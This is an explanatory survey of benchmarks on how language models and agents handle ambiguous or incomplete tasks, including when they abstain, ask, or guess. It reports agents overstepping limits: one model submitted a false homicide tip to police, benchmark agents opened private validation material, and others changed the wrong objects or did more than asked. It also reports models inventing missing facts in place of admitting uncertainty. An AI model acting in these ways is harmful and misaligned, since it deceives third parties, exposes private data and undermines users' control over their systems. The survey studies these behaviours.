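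With an informative instruction, people made no mistakes on five of the six features. Among the models, only text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003 came close to human accuracy. Both were large models that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, such as answers that people had rated highly. Two models with at least 175 billion weights but no such training did poorly, as did smaller models that had received it.

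A second test withheld the category but provided up to twenty examples, one at a time. The model or person guessed each label and then saw the correct one. Suppose a learner knows that one of the two features decides the label. After the first example, one rule for each feature remains, and every further example has an even chance of separating them. Tamkin and colleagues compared everyone with an ideal learner that guesses until the examples identify the task and is always right afterwards. After $n$ examples, its accuracy is

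$$1-\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\right)^{n-1}=1-2^{-n}.$$

A learner could do even better by not guessing on determined queries, the sentences where both rules give the same answer. These make up half of all new sentences while both rules remain possible. The last column below accounts for this.

| Examples seen | Chance that the task is still open | Ideal learner in the test | Learner that also uses determined queries |
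|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 3 | 25% | 88% | 94% |
| 5 | 6% | 97% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The best model, text-davinci-002, clearly beat the 96 human participants. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman, since the participants may have been tired or distracted by the twentieth sentence. The participants did about as well as two models without feedback training, including curie, a fairly small OpenAI model. Feedback training made a model of curie's size worse and the largest model much better.

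Every model did much worse than the ideal learner. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ideal learner considers only the two relevant features from the start. A person or a model might also consider others, such as the sentence's length or first letter, and need more examples to rule them out. But twenty random sentences rule out most of these too, so errors near the end of the prompt probably come from using the evidence badly.

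Feedback training may have helped the largest model by teaching it to use examples when instructions were vague. OpenAI did not release the training data, but some of it combined instructions with examples, and some of those instructions may have been vague. Tamkin and colleagues tested this idea on davinci, a large model without feedback training. They fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on 272 ambiguous prompts built from four of the features, then tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to surpass it over the first eight examples.

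Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied had no such effect. The model never had to choose between features in those prompts, so it could not learn how. This control makes the explanation plausible, though it doesn't show what was in OpenAI's data. The test prompts also had the same layout as the training prompts, with two features, only one of which matters, so davinci may have learned to solve this kind of puzzle rather than a more general skill.

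The request for storage buckets gives some idea of how a model handles ambiguity outside the puzzle. After the two examples with Japanese names, text-davinci-002 sometimes chose the Japanese region for a new name and sometimes chose another. It chose another region far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one separating example, which paired a name of the same origin as the new name with a bucket in Japan, made the model almost perfect on other names of that origin.

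All these models date from 2022 or earlier, and there appears to be no published rerun of AmbiBench on current ones. Its scores are therefore best read as a record of how older models performed. Its controls and its comparison with an ideal learner remain useful.

### Stating the rule

To check what a model has understood, a user may ask it. Tamkin and colleagues did this after the twentieth example and collected ten or twenty answers for each feature. The two best models labelled the sentences well and sometimes correctly named the feature when it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled to name the other features.

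*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) reports a much larger gap. In its test, each item has seven or eight attributes, each of which is low, medium or high. A hidden rule decides whether an action helps or hurts the item. For example, the action might help only if attributes 1, 2 and 4 are each low or medium. A rule can require all of its conditions to hold, at least one of them, or at least a given number. Four of the attributes never affect the outcome.

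The prompt contains 100 or 200 labelled items, and the model is given the kind of rule to look for. Liu and colleagues checked every rule of that kind and confirmed that 100 examples were enough to identify 47 of their 48 rules, and 200 were enough to identify all 48. For 82 percent of the test items, the examples left only one possible label even before they identified the whole rule. Ambiguity is therefore hardly ever the cause of a failure in this test.

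The four models were Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. They first labelled new items directly and then generated a rule, which was scored on the same items. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Conditions that must hold | Accuracy of direct labels | Accuracy of the stated rule | Attributes in the stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.52 to 0.63 | 7.2 to 7.5 |
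| At least one | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 6.9 to 7.5 |
| At least a given number | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 6.6 to 7.5 |

No model ever listed exactly the right attributes. Although instructed to list only those that mattered, the models listed nearly every attribute. Liu and colleagues call this over-specification.

Over-specification alone could account for most of the loss of accuracy. Suppose a model states the relevant conditions correctly but adds a condition on each of the four irrelevant attributes, allowing two of its three levels. If all conditions must hold, an item that should be helped meets the four extra ones with probability $(2/3)^4$, or about 20 percent. The rule still correctly classifies every item that should be hurt, so its accuracy on a balanced test is about 60 percent. If one condition is enough, an item that should be hurt is classified correctly only if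 it fails all four extra conditions. The probability of that is $(1/3)^4$, or about 1 percent, so accuracy is about 51 percent. Both accuracy figures are close to those in the table.

When a rule requires all its conditions to hold, an extra attribute does not change which cases the rule accepts, provided the model allows all three of that attribute's levels. This is probably how Qwen2.5-72B stated a rule that behaved correctly in 6 percent of such cases, even though it never named the right set of attributes.

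A model can label 83 percent of items correctly without knowing the rule, possibly by comparing each new item with similar ones in the prompt. Items that share most of their attributes often share a label, so this method beats guessing, but it doesn't produce a rule that the model could write down. The direct labels were also not especially accurate. The examples determined nearly every answer, so a perfect learner would have scored close to 100 percent.

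Given the correct rule, the models labelled 64 to 100 percent of items correctly, depending on the model and how the rule was written. With brief written reasoning, the range was 81 to 100 percent. Mistakes in applying the rule therefore explain at most part of the gap.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models parts of the answer. When the rule required all conditions to hold, telling the models which attributes mattered let them state a fully correct rule in 19 to 84 percent of cases. It never helped when the rule required a given number of conditions to hold.

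The models did not reliably use the examples to reject wrong hints. For rules that required all conditions to hold, a prompt that listed the right attributes and levels contained the whole rule, and the models repeated it correctly at least 97 percent of the time. When the researchers added one wrong level for each attribute, accuracy fell to between 31 and 97 percent, even though the examples in the prompt were enough to rule out the wrong levels.

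Asking a model to reason first, or to criticise and revise its own rule, did not reliably help, but training did. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model about a tenth the size of the largest one above, on 3,000 rules that required a given number of conditions. They tested it on new rules of that kind, with combinations of attributes absent from the training data.

| Training | Rules stated correctly | New items labelled correctly |
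|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64% |
| Stating rules | 96% | 50% |
| Stating rules and labelling items | 97% | 98% |

The small model did almost as well on the other two kinds of rule, which it was not trained on. So the larger models' failures do not mean that the task needs a larger network. But the training rules used the same three levels and the same number of irrelevant attributes as the test, so the small model may have learned a good procedure for this one family of puzzles.

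The middle row is the clearest evidence that assigning labels and stating the rule are separate abilities. After a model had learned to state the rule from the examples, it no longer did better than chance when the prompt asked for a label.

It is less clear how common over-specification is elsewhere. On MONK-1, an older puzzle with three relevant attributes, three of the models listed between 3.8 and 5.0 attributes on average, but Llama listed only 1.8. GPT-4's stated rules, as described earlier, mostly matched its answers. Users can't assume that a model's stated rule is the one behind its answers, but they can check by applying the rule to a few inputs and comparing the results with the model's answers.

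### Noticing that the evidence is insufficient

Neither test gives a model credit for replying that a prompt is ambiguous. In AmbiBench, a model that gave that reply to the bear example would be marked wrong.

*SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) tests this third ability. Each prompt describes a set of $2^8=256$ invented languages that differ in eight binary features, such as which of two words means "fox" and whether sentences begin with the subject or the verb. A logical condition in the prompt rules out half of the languages, and three dictionary entries each halve the remaining set, leaving 16.

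Two questions about the same 16 languages then follow, in separate prompts. In one case, the dictionary defines "pudo" as red, "levu" as see and "reze" as dog.

| | What does "helu" mean? | Does a sentence begin with the subject or the verb? |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining languages | All 16 say fox | 8 say subject, 8 say verb |
| Correct response | Answer "fox" | Abstain |

Both questions in a pair use the same evidence, so a model can't do well by abstaining whenever the evidence seems insufficient. Xu and Guan discarded two earlier designs because they had shortcuts. In one, a simple rule that ignored the content of the evidence scored 93 percent. In the other, the number of remaining languages revealed whether to abstain.

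The prompt also gives the full procedure: list the languages, remove those that conflict with the evidence, and answer only if the rest agree. A short program can answer all 12,288 questions correctly using only the prompt. A model that fails has therefore not followed a method it was given. Following that method is easier than realising unprompted that a request is ambiguous.

The main experiment used 1,536 questions and required models to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. Four of the eight models followed the required format often enough to be judged, all from the Qwen2.5 series. The score in the last column is the average of the share of determined questions the model answered correctly and the share of open questions on which it abstained.

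| Model | Answered when determined | Answered when open | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.249 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 0.249 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.3% | 45.3% | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.495 |
| Always answer, guessing | 100% | 100% | 0.250 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |

These models answered almost equally often whether or not the evidence settled the question. The two rates differed by at most one percentage point for each of them, and by at most 1.7 points across all eight models. When these models answered a question that the evidence settled, they were right about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve.

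Larger models scored higher, but they also abstained more often on both kinds of question, so the scores in the last column don't show that they were better at recognising ambiguity. The 32B model scored slightly lower than a program that always abstains.

Xu and Guan argue that deciding whether to answer takes at most four logical operations on three facts in the prompt. This is their response to the objection that the test demands too much of models answering silently, since following the instructions step by step would take thousands of small logical operations and the models replied in fewer than twenty tokens. Explaining the shorter method to the 14B and 32B models made no difference.

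They also let some models write out their reasoning. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model trained to reason, used about 5,400 tokens per question and scored 0.671. Judging from the published scores, it answered about 73 percent of the determined questions and about 30 percent of the open ones. Its answers to determined questions were right 88 percent of the time. With reasoning turned off, it scored 0.408 and answered about 35 percent of each kind, so leaving determined questions unanswered was a large part of its problem.

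Written reasoning alone was not enough to make a model answer one kind of question more often than the other. Qwen3-1.7B wrote nearly 3,900 tokens per question but answered both kinds at almost the same rate. The 14B and 32B models, which had no special training in reasoning, answered more often when they could write notes first, but they also answered both kinds about equally often. Only one large reasoning model was tested, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from size and how much from training.

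The questions come in groups of eight, and the 235B model got all eight right in 11 of 192 groups, compared with about 8 groups expected if its errors were unrelated, given its average accuracy. Pairs of questions about the same evidence are more informative. The model made the right decision on both questions in 51.8 percent of pairs, compared with 51.2 percent expected if its two decisions were unrelated. A model that reliably worked out the 16 languages would tend to get both right or both wrong.

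### Finding the other explanations

A model can show that a question is open by finding two explanations that fit the evidence but disagree about the answer. Newer models are good at finding such alternatives when someone asks for them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HypoSpace* with puzzles whose valid explanations they had listed in full. In one puzzle, the model sees blocks from directly above and proposes ways they might be stacked. Three stacks of one to five blocks each can have $5^3=125$ different combinations of heights. In another, the model sees the effects of disturbing parts of a system and proposes which parts could influence which.

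The model proposes one explanation at a time, and can see its earlier proposals, until it has made as many proposals as there are valid explanations. When there were 27 possible arrangements of blocks, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 found at least 95 percent of them, but the larger puzzles were harder.

| Model | Of 160 possible influence diagrams | Of 125 possible block arrangements |
|---|---|---|
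| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 65% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 79% |

Every proposal in these larger puzzles was valid, so the loss came entirely from repetition. Someone who drew 160 times at random from the full list, with repeats allowed, would find about 63 percent of the diagrams, which is more than Grok 4 found. Chen and colleagues find that models prefer certain kinds of explanation, especially simple ones, and return to them.

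Coverage was even lower in a third puzzle, which involved logical rules. But some of its rules are counted as different even though they behave identically, so a rule that a model missed may describe the same task as one it found.

Handling task ambiguity seldom requires finding every explanation, and these models could clearly find two. But they were told in the request that there was more than one, a warning that an ordinary user who sends two labelled sentences doesn't give.

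### Questions with something missing

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary use because most of its questions come without a warning that they may be unanswerable. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some questions lack a necessary fact. For example, a prescription of 5 milligrams per kilogram doesn't determine a dog's dose without the dog's weight. Others leave the user's intention unclear, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. A model gets credit for asking a question, pointing out what is missing or saying that it doesn't know.

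How well models abstained ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical cases. Model size made little difference, since Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

Training in reasoning made two models worse at abstaining, by an average of 24 percent compared with the ordinary models they were built from. Their accuracy on answerable maths and science questions improved, but they were more likely to invent a missing fact and solve the problem anyway. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

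This seems to conflict with SILICA, in which reasoning helped the 235B model. The difference may come from the prompts. SILICA's prompts define when a question is open and offer abstention as one of two permitted replies. A maths problem with a missing number looks like any other maths problem, and training rewards a model for answering those.

The written reasoning fits this explanation, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that it often expressed doubt even when the final answer did not. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems to some extent but fail to abstain. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved results for both reasoning and ordinary models. In at least some of these failures, then, the model detects the uncertainty but does not report it.

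In SILICA, a program can prove that a question is open. *AbstentionBench* is broader, but it relies on a small language model to judge whether each reply counts as abstention, and that model agreed with human judges 88 percent of the time. Many of the questions in *AbstentionBench* lack a fact about the world, and relatively few leave open which task the user means. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may be a poor guide to current ones.

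The choice of training data may matter more than any particular score. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose makers published a copy after each stage of training. Training on sample answers and human preferences improved most kinds of abstention. But abstention on questions that lacked necessary context fell sharply after training on sample answers, perhaps because the samples included few such questions.

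Training on more ambiguous prompts might therefore help, depending on which replies the training rewards. The 272 prompts that improved davinci's score on AmbiBench always required an X or a Y. The model learned to choose between two features once the examples had separated them, but it got no practice in saying when the examples had not yet done so.

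## Agents given incomplete assignments

If a model mislabels the bear, the user can correct the mistake by changing one letter. Mistakes are harder to correct when the model works as an agent, carrying out an assignment over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The software that runs the model and its tools, called the harness, passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results.

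Suppose the employee with the storage buckets asks an agent to set up storage for thirty new colleagues. If the agent assumes that everything belongs in Japan, it may create the buckets there, move each colleague's files into them and delete the old copies, which nobody can restore without a backup. Every later step depends on the first guess. If the agent checks halfway through how the company usually does things, it may find fifteen buckets in Japan that it created itself.

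Unlike a model that must answer at once, an agent can look for the missing information. It might find a policy document on the company's server that specifies where buckets belong. But searching files won't help if only the employee knows the preference.

### Forty-eight assignments with gaps

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 practical assignments, such as setting permissions on a shared folder or transcribing audio, from two existing tests. Each has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the information needed to produce it, and the constraints are limits on what the agent may do.

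In one assignment, the complete request is to count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the request is for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal includes the file's name but not what to do with it. In another, the complete request is for a sales report and specifies which data source to trust. The version with ambiguous context refers only to the "available task sources", and the version with missing context omits even that, along with the instructions for submitting the report.

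Five models (two from DeepSeek's V4 series, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, and GLM-5.3) each attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses. This gives $48\times7\times5\times4\times3=20{,}160$ runs, each limited to five minutes. A run is complete if the agent produces the required result and takes the required steps, and compliant if it breaks none of the constraints. A successful run is both. Every run was judged against the complete version, even when the agent received an incomplete one. Nobody answered the agents' questions.

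| Version | Completed | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
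| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, unclear context by 51.3, and unclear constraints by only 2.1. But unclear constraints cut compliance by 73.0 points. A user who only checks whether the work is finished would therefore notice most failures caused by unclear goals or context but miss most of those caused by unclear constraints. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more often than with complete instructions, but none of the 2,880 runs succeeded.

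Agents also used about 67,000 more tokens per run when the context was unclear than when the instructions were complete. This was an increase of more than 60 percent, possibly because they spent longer comparing data sources.

The low completion rates for unclear goals largely have the same cause as the problem with the bear sentence. A line count and a short description are both suitable summaries of a file, but only the line count passes. An agent that stops to ask which one the user wants also fails, because no reply ever comes. Agents can also fail by not following the required steps. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a report on a website's access logs that passed every check on its content, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent had not listed its tools first and had used a different dashboard from the required one.

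### Rules that nobody mentioned

It is debatable whether the agents are to blame for the zero in the last row. In one assignment, the agent has to find three possible times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. The complete version forbids the agent to open a protected profile or a "validation packet", and the descriptions of the tools that open them warn that these tools expose private information and are not needed. The version with missing constraints removes the prohibition and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful".

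An agent that opens the packet is therefore following the request. The prompt leaves the intended task open and also suggests a different one, like the instruction about animals from a user who meant the outdoors. The guidelines for writing these versions allowed similar hints in the other assignments. The zero is partly due to how the researchers wrote the prompts, so it is weaker evidence of the agents' judgement than it seems.

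Even so, the agents could have avoided most of these violations. The complete version shows that an agent can schedule the meeting without the packet. An agent that opened only what it needed would have satisfied the user whether or not the rule existed, so the ambiguity would have been tolerable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. But agents stayed within the unstated rules in only 4.7 percent of runs.

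The versions with ambiguous constraints are a fairer test, because some of the rule remains. In the meeting assignment, the agent may not retrieve "clearly credential-bearing or secret material". Across all assignments, agents broke a constraint in 53 percent of these runs. But the tool's description now presents the packet as "used to complete the final submission", so even a careful agent could conclude that opening it was allowed.

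Agents should follow some rules even when an assignment doesn't state them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Anthropic assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted a message saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, though the page contained no description of the killer.

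According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

The assignment's constraints did not clearly rule out sending the tip, but that is a poor excuse. Hardly anyone who requests example tasks could want one that involves inventing evidence for the police, so a sensible candidate class would have excluded that task from the start. By contrast, an agent cannot guess that a company keeps a particular validation packet private unless something in the prompt or the files suggests it.

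### What asking might have recovered

Agents asked for information most often when the assignment lacked a goal and least often when it lacked constraints. A missing goal is easy to notice because the agent has nothing to do, but an assignment with a missing constraint can look complete.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much these questions would have helped if someone had answered them. Whenever an agent asked, they replaced the result of the run with the same model and harness's average success on the complete version of the assignment. For a single run, the estimate is

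$$(1-C)\,J+C\,F,$$

where $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $F$ is the average success on the complete version.

Estimated success rises from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when goals are missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when constraints are missing. In the missing-constraint condition, the agents that asked averaged 64.8 percent success on the complete versions, but they asked in only 4.9 percent of runs, which gives the 3.2 percent. If every agent had asked, the same formula would give 76.5 percent, so the estimated gain is small because agents seldom asked, not because answers would have been of little use.

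The estimate may make asking look better than it is in practice. It assumes that the user's reply supplies everything that was missing, even if the agent asked about only part of it, and that the agent then does as well as if it had known everything from the beginning. It also ignores anything the agent did before asking, so a file that the agent had already opened against the rules no longer counts as a violation.

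How often agents asked also depended on the harness. Over the six incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6 percent of runs in the NullClaw harness, but in only 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. The larger DeepSeek model asked in 47.3 percent of runs in NullClaw and 3.0 percent in OpenClaw, so a developer who tests a model in one harness can't assume it will ask as often in another.

### When someone answers

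In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents ask questions and receive replies. They created 285 incomplete assignments by removing one or two pieces of information from assignments in three existing tests. They then ran trial agents on each incomplete assignment to see whether the missing information mattered. The agents always failed on some, had mixed results on others, and reliably worked out what was missing on the rest.

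Each agent attempted the incomplete versions with and without a tool for asking the user questions. A language model that could see the complete assignment played the user and answered only questions about the missing details. The table shows the share of assignments that an agent solved at least once in three attempts, on a test of tool use (MCP-Atlas) and a test of software repair (SWE-Bench Pro).

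| Test and model | Complete | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
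| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

The drop from the first column to the second is partly due to selection, because half of the MCP-Atlas versions are ones on which the trial agents had always failed. The recovery in the third column is more informative, and it suggests the estimate in AM-Bench is too optimistic. GPT-5.2 asked questions in nearly every MCP-Atlas run but solved only 74 percent of the incomplete assignments, compared with all of the complete ones. On the third test, which simulates office work, asking questions added only four to seven points for any model.

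"Constraint" has different meanings in LHAW and AM-Bench, which is why their results seem to disagree. In LHAW, a constraint can be what makes a customer a "top" customer, which changes the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37 percent of LHAW's MCP-Atlas assignments with a missing constraint and 42 percent of those with a missing goal. In AM-Bench, a constraint limits what the agent may open or change while working, and missing constraints hardly affected whether the work got done.

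Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confident but wrong assumptions, and suggest that agents may more easily notice information that is missing altogether. In AM-Bench, agents likewise asked questions more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous.

Agents also adjusted how often they asked questions based on the user's availability. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 MCP-Atlas runs. When it was told that the user was very busy, it asked 124, and its questions improved its average partial score by 17 points instead of 26.

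### Acting on the wrong thing

Some of the most damaging guesses are about which object the user means. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 software maintenance jobs such as deleting an old branch of a project or undoing a release. They wrote 32 versions of each request, 2,208 in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. The files and the correct action are the same in every version of a request.

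The researchers tested five combinations of model and harness, with no human approving individual commands. In runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required 56 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the combination. Many runs ended without any action, so the share of all runs with such errors was 27 to 46 percent.

Agents' accuracy depended most on how clearly the request identified its target. When the request named the target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 68 percent of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" where several objects were old, that share fell to 9 percent, and agents changed a wrong object in 75 percent. Describing the action more vaguely did less harm, lowering the share of fully correct runs from 51 to 29 percent.

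Agents hardly became more careful when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when the request described a contained system and in 64.0 percent when it described a shared one. A wrong guess is hardest to undo in a shared system, so a cautious agent should have acted less often there.

Ambiguity doesn't account for all of these errors. Even when the request named the target exactly, agents did more than the job required in 31 percent of the runs in which they acted, although other parts could still be vague. The test accepts only one correct action per job, so it may penalise some reasonable alternatives.

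As in AM-Bench, the harness affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model, asked in 32 percent of runs in OpenAI's harness and in 11 percent in another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking easier by offering it as a tool. DeepSeek-V4 asked in fewer than 2 percent of runs.

Agents asked questions more often when the target was less clear, but did not consistently ask more when the possible damage was greater. Ji and colleagues point out that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as "Which branch?", whereas knowing that an action is dangerous does not tell it which fact is missing. This explanation would also fit the missing constraints in AM-Bench, where nothing in the request shows the agent what to ask about.

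### Goals the user left out

A user may also leave out part of the goal because they are wrong about the agent's situation. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from the current account, and the user incurs overdraft fees.

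The experiment used 500 planning puzzles of five kinds, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. In each puzzle, the user has several goals but states only some of them. The model also sees the plan the user expects it to follow, which would achieve all the goals if the user were right about the starting situation. The model only has to list the user's goals, not act on them.

No model asked a question when the prompt just requested the list. This is weak evidence that the models tend not to ask, because the prompt called for an answer. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions first, and another language model, which had the full list of goals, replied as the user. The table shows how often two of the models listed exactly the right goals.

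| Puzzle | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma-4-26B, after replies | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, after replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking helped Gemma a great deal with the blocks and made little difference elsewhere. Qwen did worse on four of the five puzzles. After the replies, 36 percent of its lists included goals that the user did not have, up from 11 percent.

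The replies may be part of the problem, because the simulated user sometimes said things that were false. For instance, it said the list of goals in the puzzle file was complete, although the experiment was designed so that some were missing. Sikes and Sreedharan did not measure how often this happened. A model that trusted such a reply would rule out the intended task, just as it would after a mislabelled sentence about a hiker. Real users can make the same mistake, especially when they don't realise they have left something out.

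## What to do while the task is still open

A reply from the user can settle which task they intend, but it takes their time and, as in the planning puzzles, sometimes makes matters worse. A model can also go ahead without a reply in several ways.

### Five ways to handle the bear

Suppose the user has labelled only the duck and the researcher, and will now submit many more sentences, spread equally over the four types. The four remaining rules disagree only about bears in museums and hikers in meadows.

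| Response | Result under the least favourable rule | What is left for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one rule throughout | 50% of labels right | Finding the errors |
| Toss a coin wherever the rules disagree | 75% right on average | Finding the errors |
| Answer only determined queries | No errors, but half the sentences have no label | Labelling the rest |
| Give an answer for each reading | The right label is always included | Choosing a reading |
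| Ask two questions first | 100% right | Answering them |

The coin gets about half of the disputed sentences right whichever rule the user means, so every user can expect 75 percent accuracy. But if nine in ten users mean the animal rule and the tenth means the outdoor rule, a model that always follows the animal rule averages 95 percent, 20 points more than the coin.

Random labels are also harder to repair. A user who sees that every bear in a museum has the wrong label can fix them all with one correction, but that doesn't work if a coin toss gave some bears an X and others a Y. For a single action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a file, a coin toss is no better than any other guess.

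Answering only determined queries avoids errors as long as the list of candidate rules is complete. It also requires a model to recognise which queries are determined, and most models tested on SILICA could not do this. Listing the readings requires less, because the model only has to think of the rules that matter. For the bear, "X if any animal counts, Y if the scene must be outdoors" lets the user choose, while "X or Y" alone would not help.

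### Worst cases and regret

Manski's work on choosing medical treatments, where studies often leave the effects only partially identified, uses two criteria that need no probabilities. The worst-case criterion, also called maximin, picks the action whose worst possible result is best. Minimax regret looks at how far each action falls short of the best one available under each possibility, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. If $u(a,f)$ is the value of action $a$ to a user who means task $f$, it solves

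$$\min_a\;\max_{f\in I(D)}\Big[\max_b u(b,f)-u(a,f)\Big].$$

If the model has to label every sentence without asking, the coin is the best choice by both criteria. A perfect score is possible under every rule, so the shortfall is 100 percent minus the accuracy.

The criteria lead to different choices when some users have more to gain than others. Suppose only the animal rule and the outdoor rule remain. A correct label for the bear is worth 10 to a user who means animals and 2 to one who means the outdoors, and a wrong label is worth nothing.

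| Label for the bear | Value if the user means animals | Value if the user means the outdoors | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 10 |

If a model may randomise, the two criteria favour opposite answers. Under maximin, the model gives the bear a Y five times in six, because both users can then expect 1.67. Under minimax regret, it gives the bear an X five times in six, because both users then expect to fall 1.67 short of their best result. Minimax regret seems more sensible here, since maximin gives up a large gain for one user to protect a small gain for the other.

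Ignoring probabilities helps only if the model has no good estimate of what users mean. If it had a reliable estimate that nine in ten users mean animals, it should always answer X.

### When a question is worth asking

A simple calculation shows what the decision to ask depends on. Let a right label be worth 1, a blank 0 and a wrong label $-c$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess is right. Guessing beats leaving a blank if $p>c/(1+c)$. If one question would settle $N$ open sentences, asking it beats guessing when its cost to the user is less than

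$$N(1-p)(1+c).$$

With $p$ at 90 percent and $c$ at 1, a question that settles only one sentence is worth asking if the user's effort in answering it amounts to less than 0.2, a fifth of the value of a right label. The effort is rarely that small, because answering a question about the bear takes about as much effort as labelling the bear. The limit rises to 4 if the answer settles twenty sentences, and to 10 if it settles only one but a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a right label does good.

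The weak point is $p$, which the model has to estimate. If a model gives the animal rule a probability of 99 percent, it will assign the question a tenth of the value it would at 90 percent, even if this user intended a different rule.

### Choosing the question

Kobalczyk and colleagues propose a way to choose which clarifying question to ask. The model writes a sample of solutions that fit the request, along with several candidate questions. For each solution, it works out what the answer to each question would be if that solution were the intended one. It then chooses the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly.

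The score for a question is its expected information gain,

$$-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of solutions that go with answer $k$. "Does a bear in a museum get an X?" divides the four rules two and two, which gains 1 bit. "Must both features be present?" separates one rule from the other three and gains only 0.81 bits. With even splits, two questions always identify the rule. Starting with the uneven one takes 2.25 questions on average.

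A question with $n$ possible answers yields at most $\log n$ of information, reached when all the answers are equally likely. "Which of these four rules do you mean?" can therefore yield up to 2 bits. Kobalczyk and colleagues say the largest gain is proportional to $\log(|H|/n)$, where $|H|$ is the number of remaining solutions, but that is the uncertainty left after the best question, which would be zero if only those four rules remained. The mistake does not affect their experiments, which use the score above, or their conclusion that questions with more possible answers can yield more information. They still prefer questions with few answers, because a user would have to study every option on a long list.

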